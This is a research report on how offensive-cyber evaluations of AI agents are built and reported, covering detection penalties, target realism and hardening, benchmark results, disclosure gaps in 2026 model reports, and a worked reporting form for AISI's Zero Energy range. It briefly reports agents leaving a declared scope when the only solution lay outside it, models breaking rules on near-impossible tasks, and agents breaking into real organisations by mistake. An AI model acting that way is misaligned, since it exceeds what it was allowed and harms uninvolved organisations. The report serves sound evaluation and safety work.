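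Avoiding detection seems to be a separate skill from breaking in. On Irregular's set of short tasks, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in evasion the rates were 52% and 51%. A range with no penalty for detection therefore doesn't test evasion, a skill in which the stronger model had hardly improved.

The penalty for being detected can greatly reduce an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of runs without defenders, and each noisy action carries a 2% chance that defenders would permanently remove the agent. If it needs 50 such actions, its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.98⁵⁰, or 22%. If it needs only ten, the rate is 49%. Evaluators who can't add defenders can at least count the alarms each run would have set off.

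Happe and Cito point out that test environments often assume an exploit always works, while real exploits can be unreliable. Their example is EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that sometimes crashes the target. Suppose an exploit works in 50% of attempts, fails harmlessly in 30% and permanently crashes the machine in 20%. An agent that retries after each harmless failure eventually gets in 71% of the time (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2)). If it has to get through three such machines in a row, it succeeds 36% of the time, compared with 100% in a test environment where the exploit always works.

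A lack of realism can also make a target harder to attack. Happe and Cito note that scheduled tasks and users' insecure habits can be part of an attack. The red team in the mnemonic case, for example, was waiting for an administrator to log in so that it could steal a login ticket. An agent that chose the same sound plan in a range without users would fail, because no administrator would log in.

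The documents on a network matter for a similar reason. One of Liu and colleagues' routes goes through a company wiki, where an intruder can find passwords for the server that holds the company's source code. Agents broke into the wiki but didn't search it systematically, so they missed the rest of the route. Ghanem thinks software that assembles ranges automatically has trouble planting such clues, because a document in one part of the network has to be consistent with another part.

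Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes simulated employees who vary in how easily an agent can deceive them, and meeting recordings that the agent has to extract passwords from. Irregular acknowledges that some artificiality is unavoidable. An evaluator who uses simulated employees should report how often they fall for a standard trick, since gullible employees could make the whole range easy.

### "Vulnerable", "realistic" and "hardened"

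Reports often use "vulnerable", "realistic" and "hardened" loosely, although the words describe different properties. A target is vulnerable if some route leads from the attacker's starting position to the objective. It is realistic if it resembles a particular kind of real system in specific features. It is hardened if its owner has deliberately reduced the ways to attack it, for example by installing patches, removing unneeded services and turning on protections.

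| Target | Vulnerable? | Realistic? | Hardened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzle with a planted flaw | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Clinic network three years behind on patches | Yes | Yes, for a neglected clinic | No |
| Fully updated browser with an undiscovered flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server with every network service switched off | Probably not | No, because nobody could use it | Yes |

The browser is both hardened and vulnerable, which is why zero-days are so valuable to attackers. The clinic is realistic but not hardened, so an agent that takes over its network gives little evidence that it could take over a bank's. Hardening comes in degrees, so a report that calls a target "hardened" should preferably also list any usual protections that were off.

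### FrontierCyber and "fully hardened" targets

The benchmark in Irregular's *FrontierCyber* uses real phones, routers, databases and other software, and keeps their normal defences where the test environment supports them. For each challenge, Irregular fixes the system under attack, the objective, and the agent's starting access, information, tools and budget. In one challenge, the agent controls an ordinary phone app and has to copy a file from the Downloads folder. In another, its only way in is an incoming text message.

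The agent proves success by obtaining a hidden value, but Irregular also plants markers that reveal partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone that the agent attacks through the browser. A browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed, so if the name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably got past a protection, even if it never reaches the objective.

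Nobody knows the solutions in advance, so Irregular has to predict how difficult each challenge will be. It considers factors such as the starting privileges, the strength of the protections and how thoroughly other researchers have already examined the code. These are the results for the two OpenAI models:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
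| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

The overall improvement is large, but the difficulty predictions don't look very reliable. Sol did slightly better as predicted difficulty rose from Easy to Hard, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Irregular warns that a single prediction can be wrong and relies on the size of the suite to even out the errors. But the errors seem to affect whole difficulty bands, unless the bands are so small that chance explains the order.

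The zeros on Elite challenges are also weaker evidence than they look. Irregular doesn't say how many Elite challenges its assessment included, but readers can work out a maximum if the percentages are shares of challenges solved. Sol solved 34 challenges, and its highest score in any band was 17%, which could be up to about 17.5% before rounding. The other three bands must then contain at least 34 / 0.175, or about 195, challenges, which leaves at most 31 for Elite. Even 31 failures out of 31 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 9%, at the 95% confidence level. Some Elite challenges may also have no solution, because nobody planted one.

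Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", but it doesn't define "fully hardened" in the assessment or its description of the benchmark. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* refers to "hardened targets that would be protected otherwise", which comes close to defining a hardened target as one that ordinary attacks can't break. If that definition were made stricter, so that a fully hardened target is one that withstands attack, the conclusion would be true whatever Astra did.

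"Fully hardened" must mean more than "fully patched", because Astra succeeded against current software. It broke into a widely used database system through a flaw in the latest release. On an up-to-date phone, it found a way for an app that only had permission to read text messages to change or delete them. "Fully hardened" might refer to the Elite band, but Irregular never equates the two, and a challenge could be Elite mainly because the agent starts with so little access.

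OpenAI used "hardened" for targets that Astra did break. Irregular and OpenAI could make their conclusions comparable without naming any product by listing the types of protection in place, such as "sandbox on, latest patches installed, no administrator access". Such a list would reveal little to an attacker.

### Complex targets without a fixed answer

FrontierCyber leaves the route open but still sets a single objective for each challenge. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, go further. They argue that benchmarks with one predefined goal miss what penetration testers mostly do, which is to explore a complicated system, decide what deserves attention and report every flaw they can confirm. Their protocol therefore scores the findings:

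1. Security researchers list the target's known flaws.
2. A language model compares each finding that the agent reports with the list and proposes possible matches.
3. An algorithm chooses the final pairs so that each known flaw counts at most once, even if the agent reports it five times.
4. Experts periodically review the unmatched findings and add any real flaws to the list, after which software rescores the earlier runs.

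Expert review of unmatched findings matters because nobody can list every flaw in a complex system beforehand. Suppose an agent reports 40 findings, and 30 of them match a list of 60 known flaws. If the other 10 are counted as false, the agent's precision (the share of its findings that are valid) is 75%. Its recall (the share of known flaws that it found) is 50%. If experts then confirm that five of those 10 findings are real, precision rises to 35 out of 40 (88%) and recall to 35 out of 65 (54%).

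Conde and colleagues tried the protocol on three applications with 108 listed flaws. One was a hacking puzzle with a single flag but 20 listed flaws, so a conventional score would have left out most of what an agent could find there. No combination of agent and model found all the known flaws in one run. Combining the findings of three runs nearly doubled one agent's recall but lowered another's overall score because its false findings accumulated.

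These experiments show that the scoring method is workable, but not how agents perform against real systems, because two of the applications are deliberately vulnerable and the third is the puzzle. Conde and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol's usefulness depends on someone applying it to realistic targets.

A count of flaws also doesn't measure successful attacks. As Irregular points out, a flaw may be in code that the deployed system never executes or that an attacker can't reach. Conde and colleagues' protocol suits a company choosing an AI penetration tester, because the company wants to repair as many flaws as possible. A fixed objective is better for judging how dangerous an agent is, since an attacker needs only one working route.

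### Realism and repeatability

The more a target behaves like a real system, the harder it is to give two agents the same test. Searching live software for unknown flaws is as realistic as a test can be, but vendors patch flaws once somebody reports them, so the next agent faces a different target. A single-step puzzle gives stable results but leaves out most of what makes real attacks difficult. Happe and Cito recommend testing real-life problems "even if they are messy" and combining several steps, as real attacks do.

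Irregular compromises by using snapshots, which are dated versions of the whole benchmark that fix the software versions, objectives and scoring. Some challenges use the latest release of a product and others use an old release with a known flaw. Irregular labels which is which because the two kinds test different skills. An unchanged snapshot can still become easier if researchers publish a previously unknown flaw in its software, so Irregular requires evaluators to compare models on the same snapshot at the same time and to report the date.

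Its assessment of Astra says that both models faced the same snapshot but doesn't give the dates of the runs. A gap of a few weeks between runs would hardly explain a rise from 34 solved challenges to 86, but it could explain a difference of two or three. Future models may differ by no more than that.

Evaluators can keep some of the messiness and still repeat the test. If simulated users log in at random times, evaluators can save one schedule and replay it in every run. A simulated defender is harder to hold constant, because an AI model in that role won't react identically each time and its developer may update it. The report should name the defender's model and version as precisely as the attacker's.

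A model's runs can differ even on the same network. In one attempt on Liu and colleagues' first network, GPT-5.5 failed to break into a server with a standard attack toolkit, and in another it wrote its own exploit and got in. Accidents and defenders add to this variation, so a more realistic test needs more runs to detect the same difference between two models. Realistic networks are also expensive to build. Ghanem suspects good ones are rare partly because the people with the right skills are busy defending real networks.

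An evaluator with a limited budget could keep a fixed, fairly simple range for comparing models and use a smaller set of current, messy targets to judge danger. Rerunning the previous model whenever the targets change would show how much of the change in score comes from the new targets.

### The dispute over simple targets

Some researchers think results on simple targets make AI look more dangerous than it is. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, make a broader argument that supports this view. They say a risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and how much harm it would do. A benchmark identifies the hazard but provides only part of the frequency estimate, because practical obstacles may stop attackers from using the ability it measures.

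Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models could already write convincing phishing emails, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. They suggest that writing the emails may never have been what limited the criminals. Similarly, if the need to avoid defenders limits network attacks, a high score on an undefended range shows that an agent can do the part that was already easy.

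The opposing view is that many real organisations are easy targets. Happe and Cito note that corporate networks often contain outdated protocols and services. CISA's red team found a list of passwords on an open file share, and the three organisations that Claude models broke into by mistake were also weakly protected. A range with weak passwords and missing patches may therefore accurately represent many victims' networks. However, this evidence doesn't show what share of organisations are this weak.

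Since Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote, attackers have also used Claude Code in an espionage campaign, so it is no longer reasonable to doubt that they will adopt agents. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's point about harm is still sound, because the number of organisations an agent can break into may be a poor guide to the damage.

An invented example shows how both sides can be right. An agent attacks 900 small firms with weak defences and 100 large ones with strong defences. It gains control of 60% of the small firms and 2% of the large ones. A takeover costs a small firm $50,000 and a large one $20 million.

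| | Takeovers | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 540 | $27 million |
| Large firms | 2 | $40 million |

A weakly defended range would fairly represent nearly all the victims but only 40% of the losses. A police force planning for how many calls it will get would learn a lot from such a range. But an insurer of large companies would overestimate its clients' risk thirtyfold if it applied the 60% figure to them.

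The disagreement largely disappears when a report names the kind of organisation that the target stands for. AISI's phrase for The Last Ones, "a small, weakly defended company network", does this in six words. A fuller version for an invented range might be:

> The target represents a company of about 50 employees with no security staff. Its servers are six months behind on patches, antivirus software is running, and nobody responds to alarms. The target does not represent a bank, a government department or any organisation that monitors its network.

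The evaluator also needs evidence that the target resembles a real one. Irregular has some evidence because it builds its CyScenarioBench scenarios from real cyber incidents. But investigators mostly study attacks that at least partly succeeded, so scenarios built this way probably resemble breached organisations more than organisations in general. Findings from routine penetration tests would be a useful check, because they also cover organisations that the testers failed to breach.

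## What published evaluations disclose and omit

An evaluator can know where an attack started and who helped but leave both out of the published account. Happe and Cito counted how often researchers reported some of these conditions when they tested AI penetration testers.

### Research prototypes up to May 2025

Happe and Cito searched Google Scholar for "offensive security LLM" and started from ten surveys they found there. They read the papers in those surveys and followed links to others. A paper qualified if it was in English, had appeared between 2023 and May 2025, and described an AI prototype for penetration testing and a test of it on a documented target. Nineteen papers on 18 prototypes qualified.

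These are research prototypes, and nearly all of them ran on OpenAI's non-reasoning models of the time. The counts therefore don't describe what AI companies or government institutes publish now.

| What the researchers reported | Prototypes, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Success rate | 18 |
| Target released, or documented well enough to rebuild | 15 |
| Number of runs | 14 |
| Cost in dollars | 10 |
| Limit on the length of a run | 9 |
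| Comparison with any baseline | 8 |
| Progress through sub-tasks | 6 |
| Tokens used | 5 |

Nine prototypes have a published run limit. Six of these limits are in steps, from 15 to 60, and three are in time, from 10 minutes to 48 hours. The other nine prototypes have no published limit, so readers can't tell whether a failed agent gave up or ran out of budget.

The median number of runs was five. An agent that fails all five could still have a true success rate of up to about 43% (95% confidence, Wilson's method), so a score of zero in one of these papers is weak evidence that the agent can't do the task. Happe and Cito recommend at least five runs and a limit of at least 32 steps, based on the averages in the papers they reviewed. Those averages reflect the resources researchers had in 2024, not how much effort an agent needs. One of the 2026 evaluations discussed below allowed 1,000 commands.

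Only one of the eight baselines involved people. Seven prototypes were compared with another AI prototype and two with conventional scanners, with some overlap. Five of the AI comparisons used PentestGPT, which depends on a human operator, so part of the difference in score may come from that person's skill. Comparisons with scanners can also mislead. The web scanner ZAP, for example, stops after one minute by default in its baseline mode, so beating it under that setting shows only that an agent did better than one minute of scanning. Evaluations therefore need to report the conditions of the baseline as well.

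The count of 15 rebuildable targets comes from the survey's table, which lists 13 as released and two as documented. Another prototype reused two other teams' benchmarks. But according to the survey's text, only one of the benchmarks that researchers built themselves is public, and three have coarse documentation. Even a released target may not stay available. Some of the machines come from Hack The Box, a commercial training platform that restricts its retired machines to paying customers, and such platforms don't usually publish instructions for building their machines.

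Some researchers also didn't know everything in their own targets. GOAD, a practice network with five Windows servers and 30 user accounts, has dozens of possible attack paths and no authoritative list of them. When Happe and Cito used it, they could count only the accounts and machines their agent had taken over, not the share of flaws it had found. In earlier work, they used a practice machine with several flaws, and the models kept taking the same easy route. They then built a separate machine for each type of flaw.

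In their survey, Happe and Cito recorded roughly where each attack took place. Two prototypes worked on the target machine itself, 14 attacked a single machine and two attacked a network. Happe and Cito didn't count how many papers reported the agent's credentials or human help during runs, which are two of the conditions that can change a result most.

### Three evaluations from 2026

More recent reports come from larger organisations and cover much stronger models. In July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's tests of one of its own models. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the American company Reflection (2026) published in November, gives results for the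 company's first open-weight model, which anyone can download.

The table covers the whole Kimi K3 page, the offensive-cyber section of the Nova report, and the Beam report's section on cyber offence and its summary of an outside test. "Partly" means that the account mentions the condition but omits a detail that could change the score. "Not found" means only that the condition does not appear in these public texts. The evaluators may have recorded it privately.

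| Condition | Kimi K3 | Nova 2.0 Lite | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting access | Partly: network access, but not whether it included a machine or an account | Partly: a VPN connection to practice labs | Stated: a target at a given network address, or the agent's own test machine |
| Information | Partly: a known flaw on ExploitBench; nothing found for the range | Partly: guided questions on Cybench, unspecified extra context in the labs | Partly: code in some tasks and not in others; no prompts |
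| Scope | Not found | Not found | Partly: an isolated network, but no rules |
| Tools and effort | Partly: 100 million tokens and ten attempts on the range; no scaffold | Partly: a custom agent on a Kali Linux machine; no budget or number of attempts | Partly: scaffold, tools and 1,000 commands; no number of attempts |
| Human help | Partly: the word "autonomously" | Partly: an assisted phase, but no separate results | Stated: no human in the loop |
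| Target | Stated: about 20 machines, a planted path, no defenders | Partly: kinds of system, but not which or how many | Stated: 50 private challenges, by type and difficulty |

AISI and CAISI set a good example by stating the starting point in the same sentence as their main conclusion. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, in one of ten attempts. They concluded that the model could autonomously attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems "when directed to do so and given initial network access". The bullet points at the top of the page omit the starting point and report only that the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

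Their description of the starting point also closely matches the one AISI uses for its ranges in general, so readers can't tell from it whether anything unusual happened in these ten attempts. The page is marked as updated on 12 August, with no note of what changed.

### Help that readers cannot separate

The Nova evaluation mixes several kinds of help. Krishna and colleagues ran Cybench in its guided mode and report an improvement of 7.5% over an earlier Amazon model. If that means percentage points, the gain equals three of the 40 tasks.

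In one task, the model had to recover stolen data from recorded network traffic, and its success "required manual guidance through the analysis process". "Manual" suggests that a person stepped in, but it could also refer to Cybench's own guiding questions, a fixed condition that applied equally to every model. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model had human help.

Amazon's testers then used Hack The Box in three phases. The agent first worked alone, then received extra context from testers where it had failed, and finally worked interactively with a person. This order is sensible, and the extra context is close to what a bank's penetration testers would have to list as leg-ups. But Krishna and colleagues give one overall result for all three phases, so readers can't tell how much the agent did before it received help.

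The result reported for cloud security testing, a "marginal improvement (within 10% of human baseline)", is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model raised people's performance by less than 10%, or that the model's own performance was within 10% of theirs, which would be much more worrying. "Marginal" suggests the first, but the account doesn't identify the people in the baseline or describe what they did without the model.

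Reflection is clearer about human help. The model issued commands in a loop, with no human involved, until it retrieved the flag or reached 1,000 commands. The platform then checked the flag automatically.

### Reassuring results and missing effort

Krishna and colleagues concluded that Nova 2.0 Lite had not reached Amazon's critical threshold, which a model reaches if it would enable non-experts to find and exploit valuable flaws beyond what public tools allow. Reflection rated Beam's cyber risk as "Limited". For reassuring conclusions like these, undisclosed help matters less than undisclosed conditions that could have lowered the score, such as a small budget, few attempts, a weak scaffold or refusals, because an agent's failure even with help is stronger evidence of inability.

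The Nova section gives no budget or number of attempts, and doesn't make clear whether the tested version could refuse. When the model analysed flaws but didn't turn them into working exploits, Krishna and colleagues took this as a sign that its abilities "naturally align with legitimate security education". A model that can't write an exploit and one that declines to would both produce this pattern, but they pose different risks because a user may be able to persuade the second to comply. Outside organisations reviewed Amazon's biological and AI-research evaluations, but Krishna and colleagues name no outside reviewer for the cyber tests.

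Reflection discloses that it used its own general-purpose scaffold, Mirror, which it had not tuned for cybersecurity, and acknowledges that the score depends on the scaffold as much as on the model. It argues that a better scaffold wouldn't change the overall pattern of results, because success fell so steeply on the harder tasks. It also argues that the scaffold probably wasn't why most of the long CyScenarioBench scenarios went unsolved.

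This argument is weak because long tasks are where memory management and planning tools can help most. The Incalmo experiments showed how much a scaffold can add, although Incalmo did much of the attack itself. Rerunning the ten long scenarios with a second scaffold would have tested the claim directly.

Reflection also describes the results more favorably than its numbers justify. It writes that Beam "reliably handles routine, well-scoped exploitation", but Beam solved only nine of the 14 easy challenges (64%). Most of the models in the comparison solved all or nearly all of them. Without the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether Beam consistently fails the other five or failed a single attempt at each by chance.

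Irregular, which supplied the challenges, also ran its own test of Beam. Beam's average success rates ranged from 43% to 60% across categories of short tasks, and it completed none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios. Reflection's summary of that test omits the scaffold, budget and number of attempts, so readers can't compare it closely with the in-house result. Still, because the two tests agree, Beam is less likely to have a large hidden ability to carry out long attacks, unless the same weakness in set-up affected both.

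In the Kimi K3 assessment, AISI and CAISI disabled the safeguards of the closed US models used for comparison. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so the difference probably had little effect. They ran fewer tests than usual because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone. They disclose this and give that estimate a wider confidence interval.

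The published results include no confidence interval for the success rate on the range. Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Its average of 17 steps is therefore better evidence than its single complete run that it trails the strongest models.

### Scope is the least reported condition

None of the three accounts quotes the instructions that defined what the agent could attack. The omission matters most for Kimi K3, because its assessment dates from the same month that agents in another AISI exercise attacked systems on the live internet. The assessment doesn't mention internet access, but Kimi K3 probably had it, because open access was then standard on AISI's ranges.

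Reflection ran each challenge in a fresh sandbox with no outside connection. Its report also includes a rare measurement of whether the model stays within a declared scope. In a separate test, the security company Gray Swan gave Beam a capture-the-flag exercise with such a scope. Beam stayed within it in all five attempts when a solution existed there, but left it in four of five when the only solution lay outside.

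Five attempts is a small sample, but the result fits AISI's suspicion that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules. It also gives evaluators a reason to report whether each task can be solved within its scope.

### What a system card can add

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra is more informative about human help than any of the three accounts above. It includes the rule for OpenAI's experts and the one borderline request, but omits the targets' names and detailed configurations. Kimi K3's evaluators described the target thoroughly but wrote only one word about human involvement.

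The difference suits what each evaluator was testing. AISI's range is artificial, so describing it endangers nobody, while OpenAI attacked products that people use. But it also means none of these documents is a complete model to copy.

The summaries of system cards need particular care, because readers quote them most. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that the model "substantially outperforms" Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations in the card, and names four of them. This is reasonable for a summary, but it ranks the two models without giving the test conditions. A reader who wants to know what either model can do against a real company has to look up each test.

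### STREAM

Developers who want a checklist can use STREAM, a reporting standard for evaluations of dangerous abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They wrote the first version for benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

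- Threat relevance: what danger the test relates to, which results would rule that danger in or out, and an example question with an answer.
- Test construction and grading: the number and type of questions, how the scoring works, and who or what does the grading.
- Elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the methods used to draw out the model's ability.
- Performance: average or maximum scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
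- Baseline: how people performed and who they were, or why a human comparison wasn't suitable.
- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, what evidence would have overturned it, expected future performance, the time allowed for interpretation before release, and any notable disagreements.

STREAM grades how a test is reported rather than the test itself, so an evaluator could score well by fully documenting a bad test. This is reasonable, since readers can only criticise a test that somebody has described.

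*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some criteria are alternatives to each other, which left 23 to compare. At least one developer fully met eight of these, and at least one partly met another eight. No developer met the other seven, which included a full description of elicitation, an example question and a statement of what would have overturned the conclusion.

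Each evaluation on its own did much worse than this combined record. The best in the Gemini report at least partly met five of 19 applicable criteria, and the best in the Claude report 11 of 23. Two evaluations in the o3 report met 11 of 20 and 8 of 22. Developers could therefore improve considerably by copying one another.

Reed and colleagues examined a case that shows how an unexplained test condition can hide progress. OpenAI tested o3 and the older o1 on a virology benchmark with one correct choice per question, and both scored 59%. The benchmark's makers later tested both models with a harder format that requires picking every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which format it used but not how the format might affect the result, so a reader could have concluded that the newer model was no better.

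The comparison could be biased, because applying STREAM takes judgement and all three people who wrote the comparison had also helped to write the standard. To reduce this risk, they had two people assess most evaluations independently and invited each company to object. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time and appeared before the standard did. The findings are not direct evidence about cyber evaluations or about reports from 2026.

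### Evaluation Cards

In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked at far more results in much less depth. Their software combines records from leaderboards, evaluation tools and benchmark descriptions, and marks what is missing. They applied it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, not only cyber ones.

The study checked each combination of model, benchmark and scoring rule for a short list of settings needed to repeat the test. These include the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the maximum response length. For agents, they also include the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the run limits. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of combinations. The evaluation plan and run limits were always missing for agent benchmarks.

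Ghosh and colleagues also compared 180 cases in which both a developer and an outside evaluator reported a result for the same model and benchmark. On average, outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings, and developers supplied none. For 98.2% of all pairs of model and benchmark, only one party reported a result. Where several organisations reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold 52% of the time.

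The figures measure what reached the database, which may be less than what evaluators published. A developer could have given the run limit in a long PDF that the software didn't read. A field may also be empty for every agent benchmark because the sources feeding the database had no place for it. The missing data would still be a problem for readers who rely on such databases, but it would not show that no evaluator disclosed a run limit.

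Ghosh and colleagues looked for 28 fields of documentation for each of 635 benchmarks, and the median benchmark had three of them (10.7%). But only 211 of the benchmarks had a matching description for the software to import. The median benchmark therefore probably had no imported description, and its low score partly reflects that gap in the database.

### What the general standards miss in cyber tests

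McCaslin and colleagues expected that extending STREAM to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward. They are probably right about tools and effort, because those conditions affect most AI tests. Other conditions have no equivalent in the tests STREAM was written for. A virology question, for example, involves no starting position in a network and no defenders who could remove the model from it.

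| Condition | STREAM | Evaluation Cards' basic settings for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting access | No criterion | No setting |
| Information | Partly, through an example question and the elicitation methods | No separate setting |
| Scope | No criterion | No separate setting, though an evaluation plan could include it |
| Tools and effort | Elicitation methods, safeguards, model version and number of runs | Scaffold, run limits, temperature and response length |
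| Human help | Graders and baselines, but not help during a run | No setting |
| Target | The danger it relates to, and the number and type of questions | No setting |

An evaluator could follow STREAM closely in a report on The Last Ones and never mention that the agent started inside the network. A careful evaluator would probably mention this when describing the danger the test relates to, but if it were left out, checking the report against the STREAM checklist wouldn't reveal the omission.

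Happe and Cito come closer than the general standards to providing a reporting list for offensive tests. They recommend documenting which attack routes a target contains, the model's settings, the configuration of any automated baseline, success rates for each model and task, token use and cost, and the commands the agent executed, with their errors. Adding the agent's starting access, its exact instructions and permissions, and a log of human interventions would cover most of what the general standards miss.

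Cyber reports are especially likely to involve details that are too dangerous to publish. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give those details to an independent organisation, such as a government AI institute, and print the organisation's statement in the report. If OpenAI had done this for Astra's browser test, an outside body could have confirmed which protections were on without naming the product.

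### The EU's code of practice

European rules also require documentation, though mostly for a regulator. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models and requires signatories to assess four risks, including cyber offence.

A developer that signs the chapter has to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. The report must describe how the developer assessed and reduced the risks, give the results of its evaluations, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer must also describe the evaluators' resources and their access to the model. This duty doesn't cover the access to a target that the agent had at the start of an attack.

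The samples could reveal more than any of the checklists, because a sample for an agent can be the full record of a run. Five of these records would show the prompt, the first machine the agent used, the tools it called and any message a person typed to it. They wouldn't show help given outside the conversation, such as restarting a server, and five runs are too few to establish how often people stepped in.

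Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. They may remove commercially sensitive details from it. The AI Office can therefore know that an agent started with a working password when readers of the published summary do not.

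## A full statement of conditions, worked through on one test

Neither the penetration-testing guides nor the AI reporting checklists contain a form that covers every condition of an offensive cyber test, so the form below is a new one that combines several sources. It is not an industry standard. The line on human help comes from the European rules on leg-ups, and the lines on the model version and safeguards come from STREAM. Several other lines follow Siddik, who asks evaluators in a July 2026 review to state the objective and scope and to list the agent's tools, credentials and network exits. Siddik also wants evaluators to decide beforehand who can pause a run and who must notify outsiders if something goes wrong. The form omits those duties because they make a test safer without changing what its score means.

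AISI's test of Zero Energy, published on 1 December 2026, is a good worked example because AISI disclosed a lot about it, including a mistake it made.

### The range and the objective

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

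*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network in more detail. The network has three Active Directory forests, which are separately managed groups of Windows accounts and machines, one each for corporate, management and research systems. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software on the machines blocks some attacks automatically.

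According to Zorz, the agents' objective was to take over the research domain's Windows machines by obtaining the NT hash of the built-in Administrator account. An NT hash is a scrambled form of a password that Windows accepts in place of the password for some kinds of login, so an intruder who has the Administrator's hash can control the domain.

Zorz reports that the agents treated the hardened services as research problems. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of cryptography and Windows internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

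### The completed form

The entries combine AISI's announcement with details from Zorz, Constantin and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Square brackets mark details for the evaluator to copy from its own records.

| Line of the form | Entry for Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Models and dates | GPT-6.2 Astra, pre-release version, 10–13 November 2026; GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, [versions and dates] |
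| Safeguards | Off for all three models |
| Intended starting access | A Kali Linux machine (Linux with attack tools installed) that can reach the network's external hosts; no domain credentials |
| Actual starting access | As intended, but a router misconfiguration also let the agent reach internal services and domain controllers |
| Information | The objective only |
| Objective | Control of the research domain, shown by the Administrator account's NT hash |
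| Scope and rules | [Exact wording of the instructions] |
| Network exits | No internet access; [date and result of the check] |
| Tools | Kali Linux; [scaffold and version] |
| Effort | GPT-6.2 Astra, median solve: 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens, $168. GPT-6 Astra, median solve: 42.6 hours, $429. [Limits on tokens and time] |
| Human help | None; [number of times a supervisor stopped a run or approved an action] |
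| Target | Small simulated company network without cloud services or real users; no planted attack path |
| Defences on | Automated protection on the machines, single sign-on, administrator workstation, signed or encrypted internal traffic, [others] |
| Defences off or missing | Windows virtualization-based security; any person or AI responding to alarms; patches issued since the baseline, which predates September 2026 |
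| Results | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12. GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed, with one run lost to an infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol: 0 of [number] |
| Resets and rule-breaking | [Whether each run had a fresh copy of the range; number of successes outside the rules] |
| Details withheld | [What, and why] |

Starting access has two lines because the router was misconfigured. AISI intended the agents to break into the external hosts before they could reach the protected systems. Instead, the fault let them forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could contact the domain controllers directly from the Kali machine. According to Thesis9, AISI considers this in effect a position of assumed compromise, or assumed breach. The agents still had no credentials, and they had to notice the fault and work out how to use it. The form should also give the number of successful runs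 that used the fault.

The Windows protection that AISI turned off includes Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets in an isolated part of a machine's memory. AISI turned it off because it worked badly on a simulated network, where virtual machines run inside other virtual machines. Credential Guard doesn't protect the database of passwords on a domain controller, so it might not have prevented the last step, but it could have blocked an earlier one, such as stealing an administrator's login from a workstation.

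The line on resets matters because some runs must have overlapped. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took at least the median of 15.4 hours, and the rest took at least 5.3 hours each, so together they needed at least 124 hours. The four test days contain only 96. AISI very probably gave each run its own copy of the range, and readers could confirm this from the form.

### How certain the success rates are

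GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. That is the lower end of the two-sided 95% interval by the exact binomial method; Wilson's method gives 76%. A model with a true rate of 73.5% would succeed 12 times in a row about 2.5% of the time, since 0.735¹² ≈ 0.025.

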